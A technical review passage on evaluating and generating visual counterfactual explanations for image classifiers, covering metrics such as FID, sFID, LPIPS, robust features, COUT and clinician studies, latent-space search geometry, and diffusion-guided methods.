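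FID can detect noise that is strong enough to see. In *Cycle-Consistent Counterfactuals by Latent Transformations*, Khorram and Li (2022) attacked MNIST digits with PGD, which changed the pixels about three times as much as their own latent-space method did. The attacked digits had an FID of 203, compared with 23 for the latent-space method and 41 for ExplainGAN, an older counterfactual method. Real images of the target class scored 8 rather than 0 because any two samples differ a little.

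Chowdhury and colleagues ran PGD and ExplainGAN on the same pairs of digits and got the opposite order, with an FID of 16 for PGD and 26 for ExplainGAN. They computed FID from the features of an autoencoder they had trained themselves, and their attack may have been weaker. FID values from different papers are hard to compare without such details.

FID also doesn't take into account which counterfactual belongs to which original. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, point out that a generator could therefore score well by producing realistic images unrelated to the inputs. In their experiments, tiny adversarial-like changes also got undeservedly good FID scores. They suggest that the feature network may filter out such changes, or that the changes may not affect the averages and covariances.

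### Comparing with other people's photographs

In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie object to comparing counterfactuals with their own originals because the two share most of their pixels. To compute their alternative, split FID (sFID), they divide the dataset in two, generate counterfactuals for one half and compare them with the unmodified images in the other half. They repeat this ten times and average the results.

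"Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations" compares its new diffusion-based method, ACE, with the same team's earlier one, DiME, on high-resolution CelebA portraits. Lower scores are better on both FID and sFID. When the task was to change whether a person is smiling, one version of ACE had an FID of 3.21 and DiME had 18.1, but their sFID scores were closer, at 20.2 and 27.7. When the task was to change apparent age, another version of ACE had a better FID than DiME (16.4 against 18.7) but a slightly worse sFID (28.2 against 27.8). Some of ACE's advantage on FID came from leaving more of the original pixels unchanged.

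But sFID doesn't catch the dark-haired face either. Faint noise hardly changes the statistics of the half it is added to, and both halves come from the same population, so the noisy faces score about as well as unedited photographs would. This makes sFID a fairer test of natural appearance than FID, but it tests whether the faces belong to the target class only if the untouched half is restricted to that class.

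Papers also define sFID differently. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) splits the images once and averages the two cross-comparisons, while *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) divides them into several folds. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes sFID as a sliding-window score that compares local parts of the images, which would be a different measure.

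### LPIPS and robust features

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares two individual images. It passes both through a pretrained network and measures how far apart their features are at each position in several layers:

$$\text{LPIPS}(x, x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\lVert w_l \odot \left(\phi^l_{hw}(x) - \phi^l_{hw}(x')\right) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $\phi^l_{hw}$ is the normalised feature vector at position $(h, w)$ in layer $l$, which has $H_l \times W_l$ positions. The weights $w_l$ are fitted to people's judgements of which of two distorted image patches looks more like the original.

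When LPIPS compares a counterfactual with its original, it measures only how close the two images are. An unchanged image scores 0, and faint adversarial noise usually raises the score only slightly. Chowdhury and colleagues report LPIPS as a measure of sparsity, for which lower is better. Jeanneret and colleagues also use it to compare several counterfactuals for the same photograph, where higher is better because it means the explanations are more diverse.

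FID and LPIPS both rely on ordinary networks, and noise that people can't see can change those networks' features a lot. Robust FID and robust LPIPS keep the same formulas but use a network trained to resist attacks. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) reports both the ordinary and robust versions, and several earlier latent-space methods score much worse on the robust ones.

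Robust features alone, however, do not expose the dark-haired face. A robust network is largely insensitive to faint noise, so it gives the altered face nearly the same features as the original photograph, and the face still scores very well when compared with faces in general. Robust features help when the reference images are real blond people. The noise may lead an ordinary network to place the face somewhat closer to them, whereas a robust network should leave it among the dark-haired people.

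Zaher and colleagues' Semantic Margin tests whether each individual counterfactual belongs to the target class. The margin is positive if the image lies among real images of the target class in robust feature space, and negative if it remains among images of other classes. This resembles Dombrowski and colleagues' test with the ten nearest neighbours, but uses features instead of raw pixels. The margin could still mislead if nearly all the blond people in the dataset are women, because a convincing image of a blond man might then get a low margin.

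A method can also score well simply because its search minimises the same distance that the evaluation measures. Zaher and colleagues used features from a robust network in their search, so they measured the distance between each original and its counterfactual with a different robust network.

### Detectors and blur

An out-of-distribution detector estimates how unlike its training data an image is, so it mainly tests natural appearance. IM2, proposed alongside IM1, is such a check built from two autoencoders, one trained on the target class and one on all classes. It measures how much their reconstructions of a counterfactual differ, relative to the image's total brightness, and a lower score is meant to indicate a more realistic image. Hvilshøj and colleagues cite work by Schut and colleagues in which IM2 failed to identify out-of-distribution images. Khorram and Li's results on Fashion-MNIST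 also cast doubt on IM2, because their counterfactuals scored lower than real images of the target class (0.0093 against 0.012) but can hardly be more realistic.

For portraits, a simpler check is whether face-detection software still finds a face. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, the detector found no face in 3.84% of the images from an existing diffusion method and 2.44% of those from the paper's new method. The check catches badly damaged images, but the dark-haired face would normally pass.

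Chowdhury and colleagues check for adversarial noise by blurring each counterfactual and classifying it again. On MNIST, the share of PGD results in the target class fell from 100% to 74%, as expected if the decision depended on fine noise. On images of blood cells, it stayed at 99%, although they describe PGD's results as overlaid with noise. Their own method produces a series of increasingly altered images. They judged that several of the earliest images to flip the decision were adversarial, yet 99% of all the earliest images to do so stayed in the target class after blurring. A large drop is therefore good evidence that a result is adversarial, but the absence of a drop is only weak evidence that it isn't.

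Hvilshøj and colleagues propose a more detailed check, the Label Variation Score, for datasets with several labels per image. It uses a separate classifier for each label and measures how much that classifier's prediction changes between the original and the counterfactual. If a search adds make-up to a face, the prediction for make-up should change, and perhaps the one for lipstick, but not the one for smiling. The score reflects both whether the counterfactual belongs to the target class and how close it is to the original. Like Goldwasser and Hooker's attribute scores, it can't detect changes to anything that has no label.

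### Following the score as changes are added

Khorram and Li introduced Counterfactual Transition (COUT) to measure how efficiently a counterfactual changes the decision. One ranks the pixels by how much they differ between the original and the counterfactual, then copies them into the original in $T$ batches, starting with the largest changes. After each batch, the classifier scores the partly changed image $x_{(i)}$. For class $k$, the area under the curve of these scores is

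$$A_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \frac{f_k(x_{(i)}) + f_k(x_{(i+1)})}{2}$$

and COUT is the area for the target class minus the area for the original class, averaged over all test images. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

Suppose a classifier has two classes and the pixels change in ten batches. If the first batch raises the target score from 0 to 1 and the score stays there, the areas are 0.95 and 0.05, so COUT is 0.9. If only the last batch changes the score, COUT is −0.9, even though the final image is just as valid.

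COUT rewards a kind of closeness, in that the decision should flip after few pixels have changed. It doesn't test whether the image looks natural, and its only evidence for the target class is the score of the classifier being explained, the same classifier that adversarial examples are designed to fool. A successful one-pixel attack would get an almost perfect COUT, because the first batch of pixels changed would include the only one that differs between the two images.

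In Khorram and Li's MNIST experiments, PGD had a COUT of 0.47, below their own method (0.95) but above two counterfactual methods (−0.25 and −0.56). Those two methods often failed to reach the target class, which explains much of their low scores.

Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras (2026), in *Counter-DECEIVR*, use COUT and FID to evaluate counterfactual explanations of deepfake detectors. Their originals are manipulated faces, which the search must edit until the detector classifies them as real. They compute FID against these originals, so a value of 0 would mean the results still have the statistics of fakes. They argue that FID and LPIPS have "an optimum rather than a preferred direction", because a very low value means almost nothing changed and a very high one means the image was ruined. They therefore vary the strength of each method's edits and plot COUT against FID. This compares the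 methods more fairly than a single score would, but neither metric measures whether a person would find the result convincing.

For the dark-haired face, the measures would probably give these results.

| Measure | What it mainly tests | Likely result for the dark-haired face |
|---|---|---|
| FID against the originals | Closeness to the originals as a set | Very good |
| sFID | Natural appearance | About as good as for real photographs |
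| Robust FID against real blond faces | Natural appearance and target class | Poor |
| LPIPS | Closeness to the original | Very good |
| Face detector | Natural appearance | Passes |
| Semantic Margin | Target class | Negative |
| COUT | Few changes needed to flip the classifier | Moderate, because the noise covers many pixels |

### Asking eye specialists

People can judge realism directly. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to guide a diffusion model in generating counterfactual photographs of the retina. These added or removed signs of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes.

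Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers who work with eye images took part in the main test. In each trial, they saw two real photographs and one counterfactual for up to 20 seconds and had to pick out the counterfactual. All three images belonged to the same class, such as "diseased". Each participant completed 80 trials, half with diffusion counterfactuals and half with images from an older method that edits pixels using a robust classifier.

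Participants identified the diffusion counterfactuals 36.3% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 31.7% to 41.1%. Guessing would give 33.3%. Ophthalmologists spotted the older method's images 90.4% of the time, and AI researchers spotted them 80.6% of the time.

The diffusion method did worse on optical coherence tomography scans, which show the retina in cross-section. Ophthalmologists identified the counterfactuals more often than chance for every class, including 66.7% of those meant to look healthy. In scans of severe disease, the method filled cavities with plausible tissue but did not restore the normal thickness of the retina's layers.

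In another test, five ophthalmologists graded 20 real retinal photographs and 20 counterfactuals as healthy or diseased. They gave the intended answer for 81% of the real images and 78% of the counterfactuals. This tests whether a counterfactual looks like its target class, which the odd-one-out test measures only indirectly.

The similar grading results are encouraging, but the test was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Ilanchezian and colleagues had also chosen counterfactuals that more than five participants had judged to be real in the earlier test, and some of the authors were among the raters. Neither test measured how close the counterfactuals were to their originals, because the raters didn't see them side by side.

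### What papers in 2025 and 2026 report

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) noted that differences in evaluation made counterfactual methods hard to compare. More recent papers share several measures but combine them differently. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* reports the flip rate (the share of images that reach the target class), FID and sFID. Chowdhury and colleagues report FID, LPIPS, pixel distance and validity before and after blurring. Ntrougkas and colleagues use the flip rate, COUT, FID, LPIPS and SSIM, an older measure of structural similarity between two images. Zaher and colleagues use one of the broadest sets, adding robust FID, robust LPIPS and the Semantic Margin to the usual scores.

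Other papers put more weight on whether a counterfactual also flips another model's prediction. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) and Bender and colleagues report a non-adversarial rate, the share of successful counterfactuals that also flip a separately trained classifier. They treat this rate as a measure of fidelity to the model rather than of realism. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* reports the flip rate, COUT, LPIPS, FID and sFID, and also uses vision-language models instead of people to rate the images. Such ratings are cheaper than a study with ophthalmologists, but these models are neural networks too, so someone has to check their ratings against people's.

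## Why do some latent-space counterfactuals still come out distorted or adversarial?

Zaher and colleagues used StyleGAN generators to test the latent search of Dombrowski and colleagues on photographs of animals, human faces and plant leaves. Some results were deformed. One had crooked eyes and no clear class, another had an unnaturally long face, and a leaf had a spike that real leaves don't have. Other results still looked like the original class, although the classifier assigned them to the target class.

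These faults have different causes. The leaf is deformed because the generator can produce images unlike any real photograph, and a better generator could prevent this. A normal-looking cat gets the label "dog" because the classifier is wrong about a plausible image, so even a perfect generator could produce that cat.

The distinction is easy to miss because Zaher and colleagues define the data manifold as the set of images the generator can produce. A latent search can never leave that set, so calling its result "off-manifold", as they do, only makes sense relative to real images.

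### Codes far from the training codes

Many GANs draw their training codes from a 512-dimensional bell curve, in which each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1. The square of each coordinate averages 1, so the squared length of a code averages 512, and

$$\lVert z\rVert \approx \sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$$

The length of a code varies little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The bell curve is highest at the centre, but almost no codes lie there because the centre has so little volume. Training therefore fits the generator only on a thin shell of codes, and its outputs for all other codes are extrapolations.

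Nothing in a plain latent search keeps the code on this shell. If the search moves the code by a distance $r$ at right angles to the code, the new length is $\sqrt{512 + r^2}$. A move of 10 gives a length of 24.7, and fewer than one in 500 random codes are longer than that. A move of 20 gives 30.2, more than ten standard deviations above the average. Two random codes are typically about 32 apart, so a search can leave the shell well before it has moved that far. In *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024) describe this as "falling off" the data manifold.

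Dombrowski and colleagues argue informally that small steps keep the code, and therefore the image, in regions of high probability. This is reasonable for a few steps, but hundreds of small steps can move the code a long way.

A straight line between two random codes leaves the shell in the other direction, toward the origin. The midpoint has an average squared length of 256, so its length is about 16, more than nine standard deviations below the average length of a random code.

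StyleGAN rescales every latent code to the same length before using it, so length probably had little to do with the deformed images in Zaher and colleagues' experiments. VAEs don't rescale their codes this way, so a code's length could still distort their images.

### Gaps that a connected latent space bridges

A generator is a continuous function, so a gradual change to the latent code produces a gradual change in the image. Real images don't have to be connected in this way. For example, there are no photographs of animals halfway between a cat and a dog, but a generator that produces both from one connected latent space has to produce images in between.

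Suppose real data occur only at −1 and 1, and the generator is $g(z) = \tanh(10z)$, with $z$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Most codes decode to points close to −1 or 1, but about 12% decode to values between −0.9 and 0.9, where there are no data. Making the generator ten times steeper lowers this share to about 1%, but no continuous generator can lower it to zero. A search that starts near −1 and stops as soon as the classifier's decision changes, say at 0, ends in the middle of the gap. A higher threshold may carry the search across if the score keeps rising all the way to the other side, but this isn't guaranteed because the classifier had no training examples in the gap.

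Pegios and colleagues demonstrated the problem using points on a gently wavy sheet in three-dimensional space. They removed the points from the middle and trained a flow and a VAE on the rest. In the flow's latent space, searches for a counterfactual passed through the hole. A flow can stretch and bend the latent space, but it can't create a hole in it because every layer has to be reversible. Plain gradient steps in the VAE's latent space also strayed from the data.

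Dombrowski and colleagues' theorems don't rule this out, because they only concern movement perpendicular to the data manifold. The hole lies within the sheet, so a path can cross it without moving in that direction. Their condition on how well the flow fits the data also allows the flow to assign a small share of its probability to the hole.

Even where the data have no gaps, following a straight line through latent space can produce distorted images. The generator is nonlinear, so equal steps in the code can change the image by very different amounts, and the straight line between two codes is usually not the shortest path between the two images. When Zaher and colleagues followed a straight line between the codes of two real images, the images along the way had warped shapes, deformed textures and an ambiguous class.

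### Plausible images that fool the classifier

Stutz and colleagues, who showed that pixel attacks leave the manifold almost at right angles, also looked for adversarial examples on the manifold. They define an on-manifold adversarial example for an image with true label $y$ as a changed version $\tilde{x}$ for which

$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad\text{but}\quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \ \text{ for every } y' \neq y$$

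Here $f(\tilde{x})$ is the class the classifier chooses and $p$ is the true distribution of labels. The classifier no longer gives the label $y$, but $y$ is still the most likely label under $p$. This resembles Freiesleben's misclassification criterion, but also requires the image to stay on the manifold.

Nobody knows $p$ for real images, so Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class. Each is a VAE-GAN, which combines the encoder of a VAE with the discriminator of a GAN, and its codes have ten numbers. For an image with label $y$ and code $z$, their attack finds the change $\zeta$ to the code that solves

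$$\max_{\zeta}\ \ell\big(f(g_y(z + \zeta)),\, y\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |\zeta_i| \le 0.3 \text{ for every } i$$

where $g_y$ is the generator for class $y$ and $\ell$ is the classification loss. They also kept every coordinate of the new code between −2 and 2, which limits drift into regions that training didn't cover.

A generator trained only on eights should produce only eights, so if the classifier labels the result as something else, the classifier is wrong. A counterfactual search can't restrict its generator to one class because it has to be able to change the class. It normally uses one generator for all classes and accepts the first image that the classifier assigns to the target class, whether or not the true class has changed. Dombrowski and colleagues formally define a counterfactual as the closest image that lies in the layer of data and that the classifier assigns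 to the target class with enough confidence. This definition also sets no condition on the true label.

The attack produced meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten eight or the collar of a pullover. On FONTS, where the program that draws the letters is an exact generator, it found shifts and rotations that made the classifier fail. These examples were much harder to find than adversarial examples in pixel space, and usually involved larger changes to the pixels. With learned generators, some of the images were not really on the manifold. One letter A was irregular, and most of the altered CelebA faces were not very realistic.

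Stutz and colleagues then trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. Networks with lower test error were also harder to fool with on-manifold adversarial examples. This correlation was strong for FONTS and EMNIST and weaker for the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST. The success rate of pixel attacks hardly changed with test error. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on new images of the kind the classifier should handle.

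If so, every imperfect classifier has them. Dombrowski and colleagues' hair classifier mislabels 6% of test faces, so it classifies some plausible dark-haired faces as blond, and a latent search may reach one of these before it reaches a face with blond hair. These examples can occur without any error in the generator, unlike the wrong result for the linear classifier with a weight of −300.

The same search can improve a classifier. When Stutz and colleagues added on-manifold adversarial examples to the training data, test accuracy rose substantially on FONTS, less on EMNIST and hardly at all on Fashion-MNIST, where the generator matched the data less well. *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* (2021) takes a similar approach, using a normalizing flow on small colour photographs. Attack research still uses generators too, as in *Latent Geometric Chords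 for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026).

### Measuring a latent step by its effect

A plain latent search treats all steps of the same length alike, even if one barely changes the image and another changes it completely. Pegios and colleagues instead measure a step by the change it causes, using a pullback metric. Let $J$ be the generator's Jacobian, as before, and let $M = J^\top J$. The squared length of a small step $\Delta z$ is then

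$$\Delta z^\top M\,\Delta z = \lVert J\Delta z\rVert^2 \approx \lVert g(z+\Delta z) - g(z)\rVert^2$$

To descend as steeply as possible under this metric, the search multiplies the gradient with respect to the code by $M^{-1}$. If $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, the resulting change to the image points along

$$-J(J^\top J)^{-1}J^\top\,\nabla\ell$$

This expression keeps only the part of the ordinary pixel step that lies along directions in which the generator can change the image. A plain latent step instead multiplies the pixel gradient by $JJ^\top$, which also shrinks the components along directions in which the generator has little effect on the image.

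So the basic pullback metric removes some of the protection that plain latent search provides. The earlier generator $g(z_1, z_2) = (z_1,\ 0.01z_2)$ can move a point in every direction, so the metric leaves the gradient $(1, 10)$ unchanged, and the search moves almost perpendicular to the line, as a pixel search does. The metric also leaves the gradient unchanged for any flow. When the latent code has fewer dimensions than the image, the metric still excludes directions that the generator can't produce, but it doesn't keep the search away from gaps or poorly trained regions.

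Pegios and colleagues' method avoids this problem with an additional term. The decoder of their VAE returns a mean $\mu(z)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(z)$ for each value in the data, and the metric is

$$M = J_\mu^\top J_\mu + J_\sigma^\top J_\sigma$$

They construct $\sigma$ so that it is small near the codes of training examples and grows with distance from them. At the edge of the data, $\sigma$ changes quickly, so steps in that direction are long under the metric, and multiplying by $M^{-1}$ shrinks them. On the sheet with the hole, this made paths across the hole long under the metric, and the search stayed near the data. They call the method RSGD, for Riemannian stochastic gradient descent. A variant, RSGD-C, measures changes in the last-layer features of the classifier it explains instead of changes in the data values.

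Plain latent descent and RSGD were both tested on tables of personal data, with latent codes of five numbers. In the Adult dataset, the searches started from 7,859 people whom the classifier had correctly placed in the lower income group. After 150 steps, plain latent descent had flipped 99% of the decisions and RSGD had flipped 97%. The average distance to the nearest training record was 0.41 for plain latent descent and 0.05 for RSGD.

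Much of this difference comes from letting plain descent run too long. Plain descent had already flipped 99% of the decisions after 50 steps, when the average distance was 0.20. The next 100 steps raised the average score only from 0.93 to 0.94 but doubled the distance. RSGD had flipped only 70% after 50 steps and needed more steps to match plain descent. When Pegios and colleagues compared the methods at equal confidence, the new methods still stayed closer to the data.

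The benefit was much smaller on a credit dataset. After 150 steps, the average distance was 0.026 for plain descent and 0.024 for RSGD, but RSGD flipped 93% of the decisions while plain descent flipped all of them. None of these experiments used photographs. Pegios and colleagues acknowledge that the metric depends on a reliable estimate of uncertainty, and that existing methods for estimating it in VAEs work only in low-dimensional spaces.

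### A path from a real image of the target class

Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), a method from Zaher and colleagues, changes both the metric and the starting point. It measures changes to the image using the features of a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained to resist adversarial attacks. The metric combines features from five depths of this network, weighted so that large layers don't dominate. The classifier that the counterfactual explains is a separate network and doesn't need to be trained this way.

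A geodesic is the shortest path between two points on a curved surface. PCG represents it by a chain of codes $z_0, \ldots, z_T$, with $T = 10$ in most experiments, and minimises the chain's energy

$$E = \frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_k w_k\,\big\lVert h_k(g(z_{i+1})) - h_k(g(z_i))\big\rVert^2$$

where $h_k$ gives the features at depth $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight for that depth. Squaring the differences favours even progress. If the features have to change by a total of $L$ in a straight line, ten equal steps have an energy of $L^2/2$ (for one layer with a weight of 1). Making the whole change in one step and leaving the other nine idle costs $5L^2$, ten times as much.

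Zaher and colleagues compared this metric with alternatives by computing paths between the same pairs of real images. Paths that minimised pixel distance blended the two images incoherently. With the features of an ordinary ResNet-50, the images along the path made more sense but still faded or changed class abruptly. With the robust features, the changes were smooth and the animals kept a clear class for longer.

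To find a counterfactual that turns a cat into a dog, PCG works in two phases.

**Phase 1** encodes the cat photograph as $z_0$ and a real photograph of any dog as $z_T$. The codes between them start on a straight line. For 200 steps, PCG keeps both ends fixed and moves the codes in between to lower the energy, which bends the line into an approximate geodesic. The dog's pose and background may be completely different from the cat's.

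**Phase 2** lasts 300 steps and also moves the end of the path. It minimises

$$E + \lambda\,\ell(f(g(z_T)), t)$$

The energy pulls the dog towards the original cat, while the classification loss keeps it in the target class $t$. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.0001 and increases fivefold every 50 steps, ending at about 0.3. At each increase, PCG also takes the image closest to the cat among those on the path that the classifier classifies as a dog, makes it the new end point, and fills in new points to restore the original number. The final end point is the counterfactual.

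The schedule for $\lambda$ matters. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.0001, only 37% of the end points were still in the target class when the search finished. With $\lambda$ fixed at 4, 87% were, but the average LPIPS distance from the original was 0.51. The rising schedule kept 95% in the target class at an average distance of 0.21. The choice of starting dog seems to matter little. For each cat, the final images from 15 different starting dogs differed from each other by only about a fifth as much as two random photographs of dogs.

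The formula for the robust metric implies that adversarial changes have low energy, although Zaher and colleagues say the metric penalizes them heavily. A robust network's features hardly respond to faint noise, so adding such noise to an image takes almost no energy. A nearly unchanged cat image that fools the classifier therefore has both low energy and a low classification loss, which makes it an excellent solution in Phase 2. The search for a new end point doesn't prevent this either, because it uses the classifier to determine which images are dogs.

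The starting point better explains why PCG seldom returns such a cat. The search begins with a real dog and moves towards the cat, so it passes through images that look like dogs, whereas a search that begins with the cat can stop at the first image that fools the classifier. The metric may still help by keeping the images along the path coherent. Zaher and colleagues varied the robust network, its layers and $\lambda$, but every test used the same path and started from a real dog, so the results don't show how much the starting point and the metric each contribute.

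### Results on animal faces

AFHQ contains high-resolution photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. Zaher and colleagues trained a StyleGAN2 generator on it and explained classifiers that distinguish two of the three groups. All the methods used the same generator and encoder. The FID scores below use real images of the target class as the reference.

| Method | FID | Robust FID | Robust LPIPS | Semantic Margin | Flip rate |
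|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 18.5 | 50.1 | 0.67 | −0.48 | 98% |
| Plain latent descent | 23.5 | 46.7 | 0.79 | −0.14 | 92% |
| RSGD | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 96% |
| RSGD-C | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 94% |
| PCG | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 95% |

The flip rates are similar, so the classifier's decision indicates almost nothing about image quality. REVISE flipped the most decisions but had the worst robust FID and the lowest Semantic Margin, which means its results typically remained among animals of the wrong class. Its penalty on pixel distance also gave it the smallest Euclidean pixel change of the five methods.

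Zaher and colleagues describe all the REVISE results they show as adversarial examples. Judging by the scores, though, the changes were probably larger than the nearly invisible ones a pixel search makes. REVISE's robust LPIPS of 0.67 is about four times PCG's, so its images changed considerably in the robust network's features without becoming convincing members of the target class. The same is true of plain latent descent, which also changed the pixels more than PCG did. Many of these results are probably better described as distorted than as adversarial.

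The comparison with Pegios and colleagues' methods is less fair. Zaher and colleagues had to adapt RSGD to a GAN, which has no uncertainty estimate, so they used the metric without $\sigma$, the part of the method that penalizes leaving the data. The results show that the basic pullback metric isn't enough for these photographs, but they don't show whether the full method would be.

### Do robust measures favour a robust method?

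PCG minimises changes in robust features, and its largest leads are on measures that also use robust features. Scoring the results with a second robust network prevents PCG from being tuned to the exact network that scores it. But training against attacks tends to make different networks respond to similar features, so a search guided by one robust network may score well on another even where people would see little improvement.

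PCG also has the best ordinary FID, 8.3 against 12.7 for the next best method, and the best ordinary LPIPS, 0.24 against 0.59. It therefore ranks first even without robust features, though they change the size of its lead. The FID of plain latent descent is 2.8 times PCG's, and its robust FID is 5.1 times PCG's. The order of the weaker methods also changes, since REVISE beats plain descent on FID but not on robust FID.

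Starting from a real dog also helps PCG on FID, robust FID and the Semantic Margin. A method that returned that dog unchanged would do extremely well on all three, although it would show a different animal in a different pose. These scores therefore have to be read together with LPIPS, which measures distance from the original image. PCG's results are the closest to the originals by LPIPS, so it is not simply returning the dog.

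The exact values are less certain than the ranking. PCG's Semantic Margin is 0.74 in the main comparison but 0.42 in a test of different robust networks that includes the same default settings, though both values are far above those of the other methods. All of these judgements come from networks rather than people.

### Why plain latent descent worked in its authors' tests

Dombrowski and colleagues found that plain latent descent produced convincing nines, blond faces and enlarged hearts. The same method had the worst FID of the five methods compared on AFHQ. Several differences between the experiments could explain why the results differ.

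The tasks differed in how much the image had to change. Lightening someone's hair or closing the top of a four is a small change, and many real images lie between the start and the result. Turning a cat into a dog changes the ears, muzzle and fur together, and the search has to cross a region that contains no images of real animals.

The generators also differed. Dombrowski and colleagues' main results come from flows trained on the same data as the classifier, and a flow reproduces the original exactly. Zaher and colleagues used GANs with a trained encoder, for which the theoretical guarantees are weaker. But Dombrowski and colleagues also got reasonable faces from GANs, so the type of generator probably isn't the whole explanation.

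The stopping rule may be just as important. Dombrowski and colleagues stopped each search as soon as the target score reached 0.99, whereas Zaher and colleagues ran every method for 500 steps. The fixed number of steps suits PCG, because its energy term keeps pulling the result back towards the original. Plain latent descent has no such term, so any steps after the decision has flipped only take the result further away. Pegios and colleagues' results on the Adult data show how much harm these extra steps can do. The long distances that plain descent covered on AFHQ are consistent with this explanation, but a fair test would run it again and stop at 0.99.

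Finally, the classifiers differed. Dombrowski and colleagues' face classifier takes 64 by 64 pixel images, whereas the AFHQ images are much larger, and networks tend to be easier to fool at higher resolutions. Zaher and colleagues tested the classifier's role directly by running plain latent descent on AFHQ with a classifier fine-tuned from the robust ResNet-50.

| Method | Classifier | FID | Robust FID | Robust LPIPS |
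|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain latent descent | Ordinary | 25.4 | 39.7 | 0.71 |
| Plain latent descent | Robust | 13.2 | 16.6 | 0.32 |
| PCG | Ordinary | 8.5 | 9.4 | 0.19 |

Changing only the classifier closed about three quarters of the gap to PCG on robust FID, and almost as much on ordinary FID. The generator could still produce the same deformed animals, but the search found them less often because the robust classifier's gradient pointed towards them less strongly. Some results still had irregular fur or changed more of the animal than necessary. The generator's gaps are therefore only part of the problem on AFHQ, and the ordinary classifier's errors account for much of the rest. But replacing the classifier does not help someone who needs to explain the ordinary one, because the new counterfactuals describe a different model.

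## Do diffusion and flow models remove the need to choose between pixels and latents?

Latent search produces realistic images because its generator has learned how pixels vary together in real images. A diffusion model can learn this without a compact code, by training to remove noise, and can apply it directly to pixels. A search that edits pixels could therefore also produce a realistic change, such as blond hair, instead of faint noise.

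An experiment in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* suggests that the diffusion model matters more than the choice of space. The paper's method, LDCE, works on codes from an autoencoder that compresses photographs. A plain gradient search on these codes produced only imperceptible, adversarial changes, while running a diffusion model on the same codes produced more meaningful ones. The plain search probably failed because the autoencoder has to preserve a lot of fine detail, so its codes can also carry adversarial noise, and nothing in the search favours codes that decode to realistic images.

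### Guided denoising

To turn the dark-haired CelebA face blond with a diffusion model, a counterfactual method can proceed as follows.

1. Mix the photograph $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_k = \sqrt{a_k}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_k}\,\epsilon$. As the noise level $k$ rises, $a_k$ falls from 1 towards 0. At $a_k = 0.5$, the photograph and the noise each have a weight of about 0.71.
2. Let the network predict the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x_k)$, and remove it to estimate the clean image, $\hat{x} = \big(x_k - \sqrt{1-a_k}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_k)\big)/\sqrt{a_k}$.
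3. Classify $\hat{x}$ and compute the gradient of a loss $L$, which combines the classification loss for "blond" with a penalty for moving away from the original.
4. Take one denoising step, shifted against the gradient: $x_{k-1} = \mu_k - \Sigma_k \nabla L + \text{fresh noise}$. Here $\mu_k$ is where the step would lead on average without guidance, and $\Sigma_k$ is the variance of the fresh noise.
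5. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.

The earlier example, with data on the line $x_2 = 0$ and the classifier $f(x) = x_1 + 10x_2$, shows why this can work without a latent code. A perfect denoiser removes anything in the second coordinate as noise. The classifier's gradient pushes the point mostly in that direction, but later denoising steps remove that part of the push and keep only the movement along the line. Some methods also pass the gradient back through the clean estimate, which turns $(1, 10)$ into a multiple of $(1, 0)$ before the step is taken. The matrix $JJ^\top$ had the same effect in latent search.

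A trained denoiser is imperfect, so, as with an imperfect generator, the search can still end in the wrong class.

### Why the classifier needs a clean image

Step 3 classifies the estimate $\hat{x}$ instead of the noisy image because developers normally train classifiers on clean photographs. A noisy image lies far from the data manifold, and training hardly constrains the classifier's output there.

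In the line example, at $a_k = 0.5$, the noise in the second coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.71, which shifts the score by about 7. The points $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ contribute only −0.71 and 0.71 to the score after mixing, so the score depends almost entirely on the noise. A real network's gradient also varies with the input, and at an image this noisy it mostly reflects how the network responds to noise, so following it can produce an adversarial example.

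General image generators often use a classifier trained on noisy images for guidance, but training one here would produce a different classifier from the one that needs explaining.

The clean estimate also has a drawback, as it is blurred when the noise is heavy. Many photographs could lie beneath that noise, and a network that has to estimate the clean image in one step returns something like their average. Much of the difference between diffusion methods is in how they obtain a better clean image or handle a poor one.

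### DiME, DVCE and ACE

*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) introduced DiME, the first counterfactual method to use a diffusion model. DiME avoids the blurred estimate by running unguided denoising from the current noisy image to a clean one at every step. It computes the gradient at the clean image, divides it by $\sqrt{a_k}$ to apply it to the noisy image, and takes a single guided step. It then starts the inner denoising again from the resulting image.

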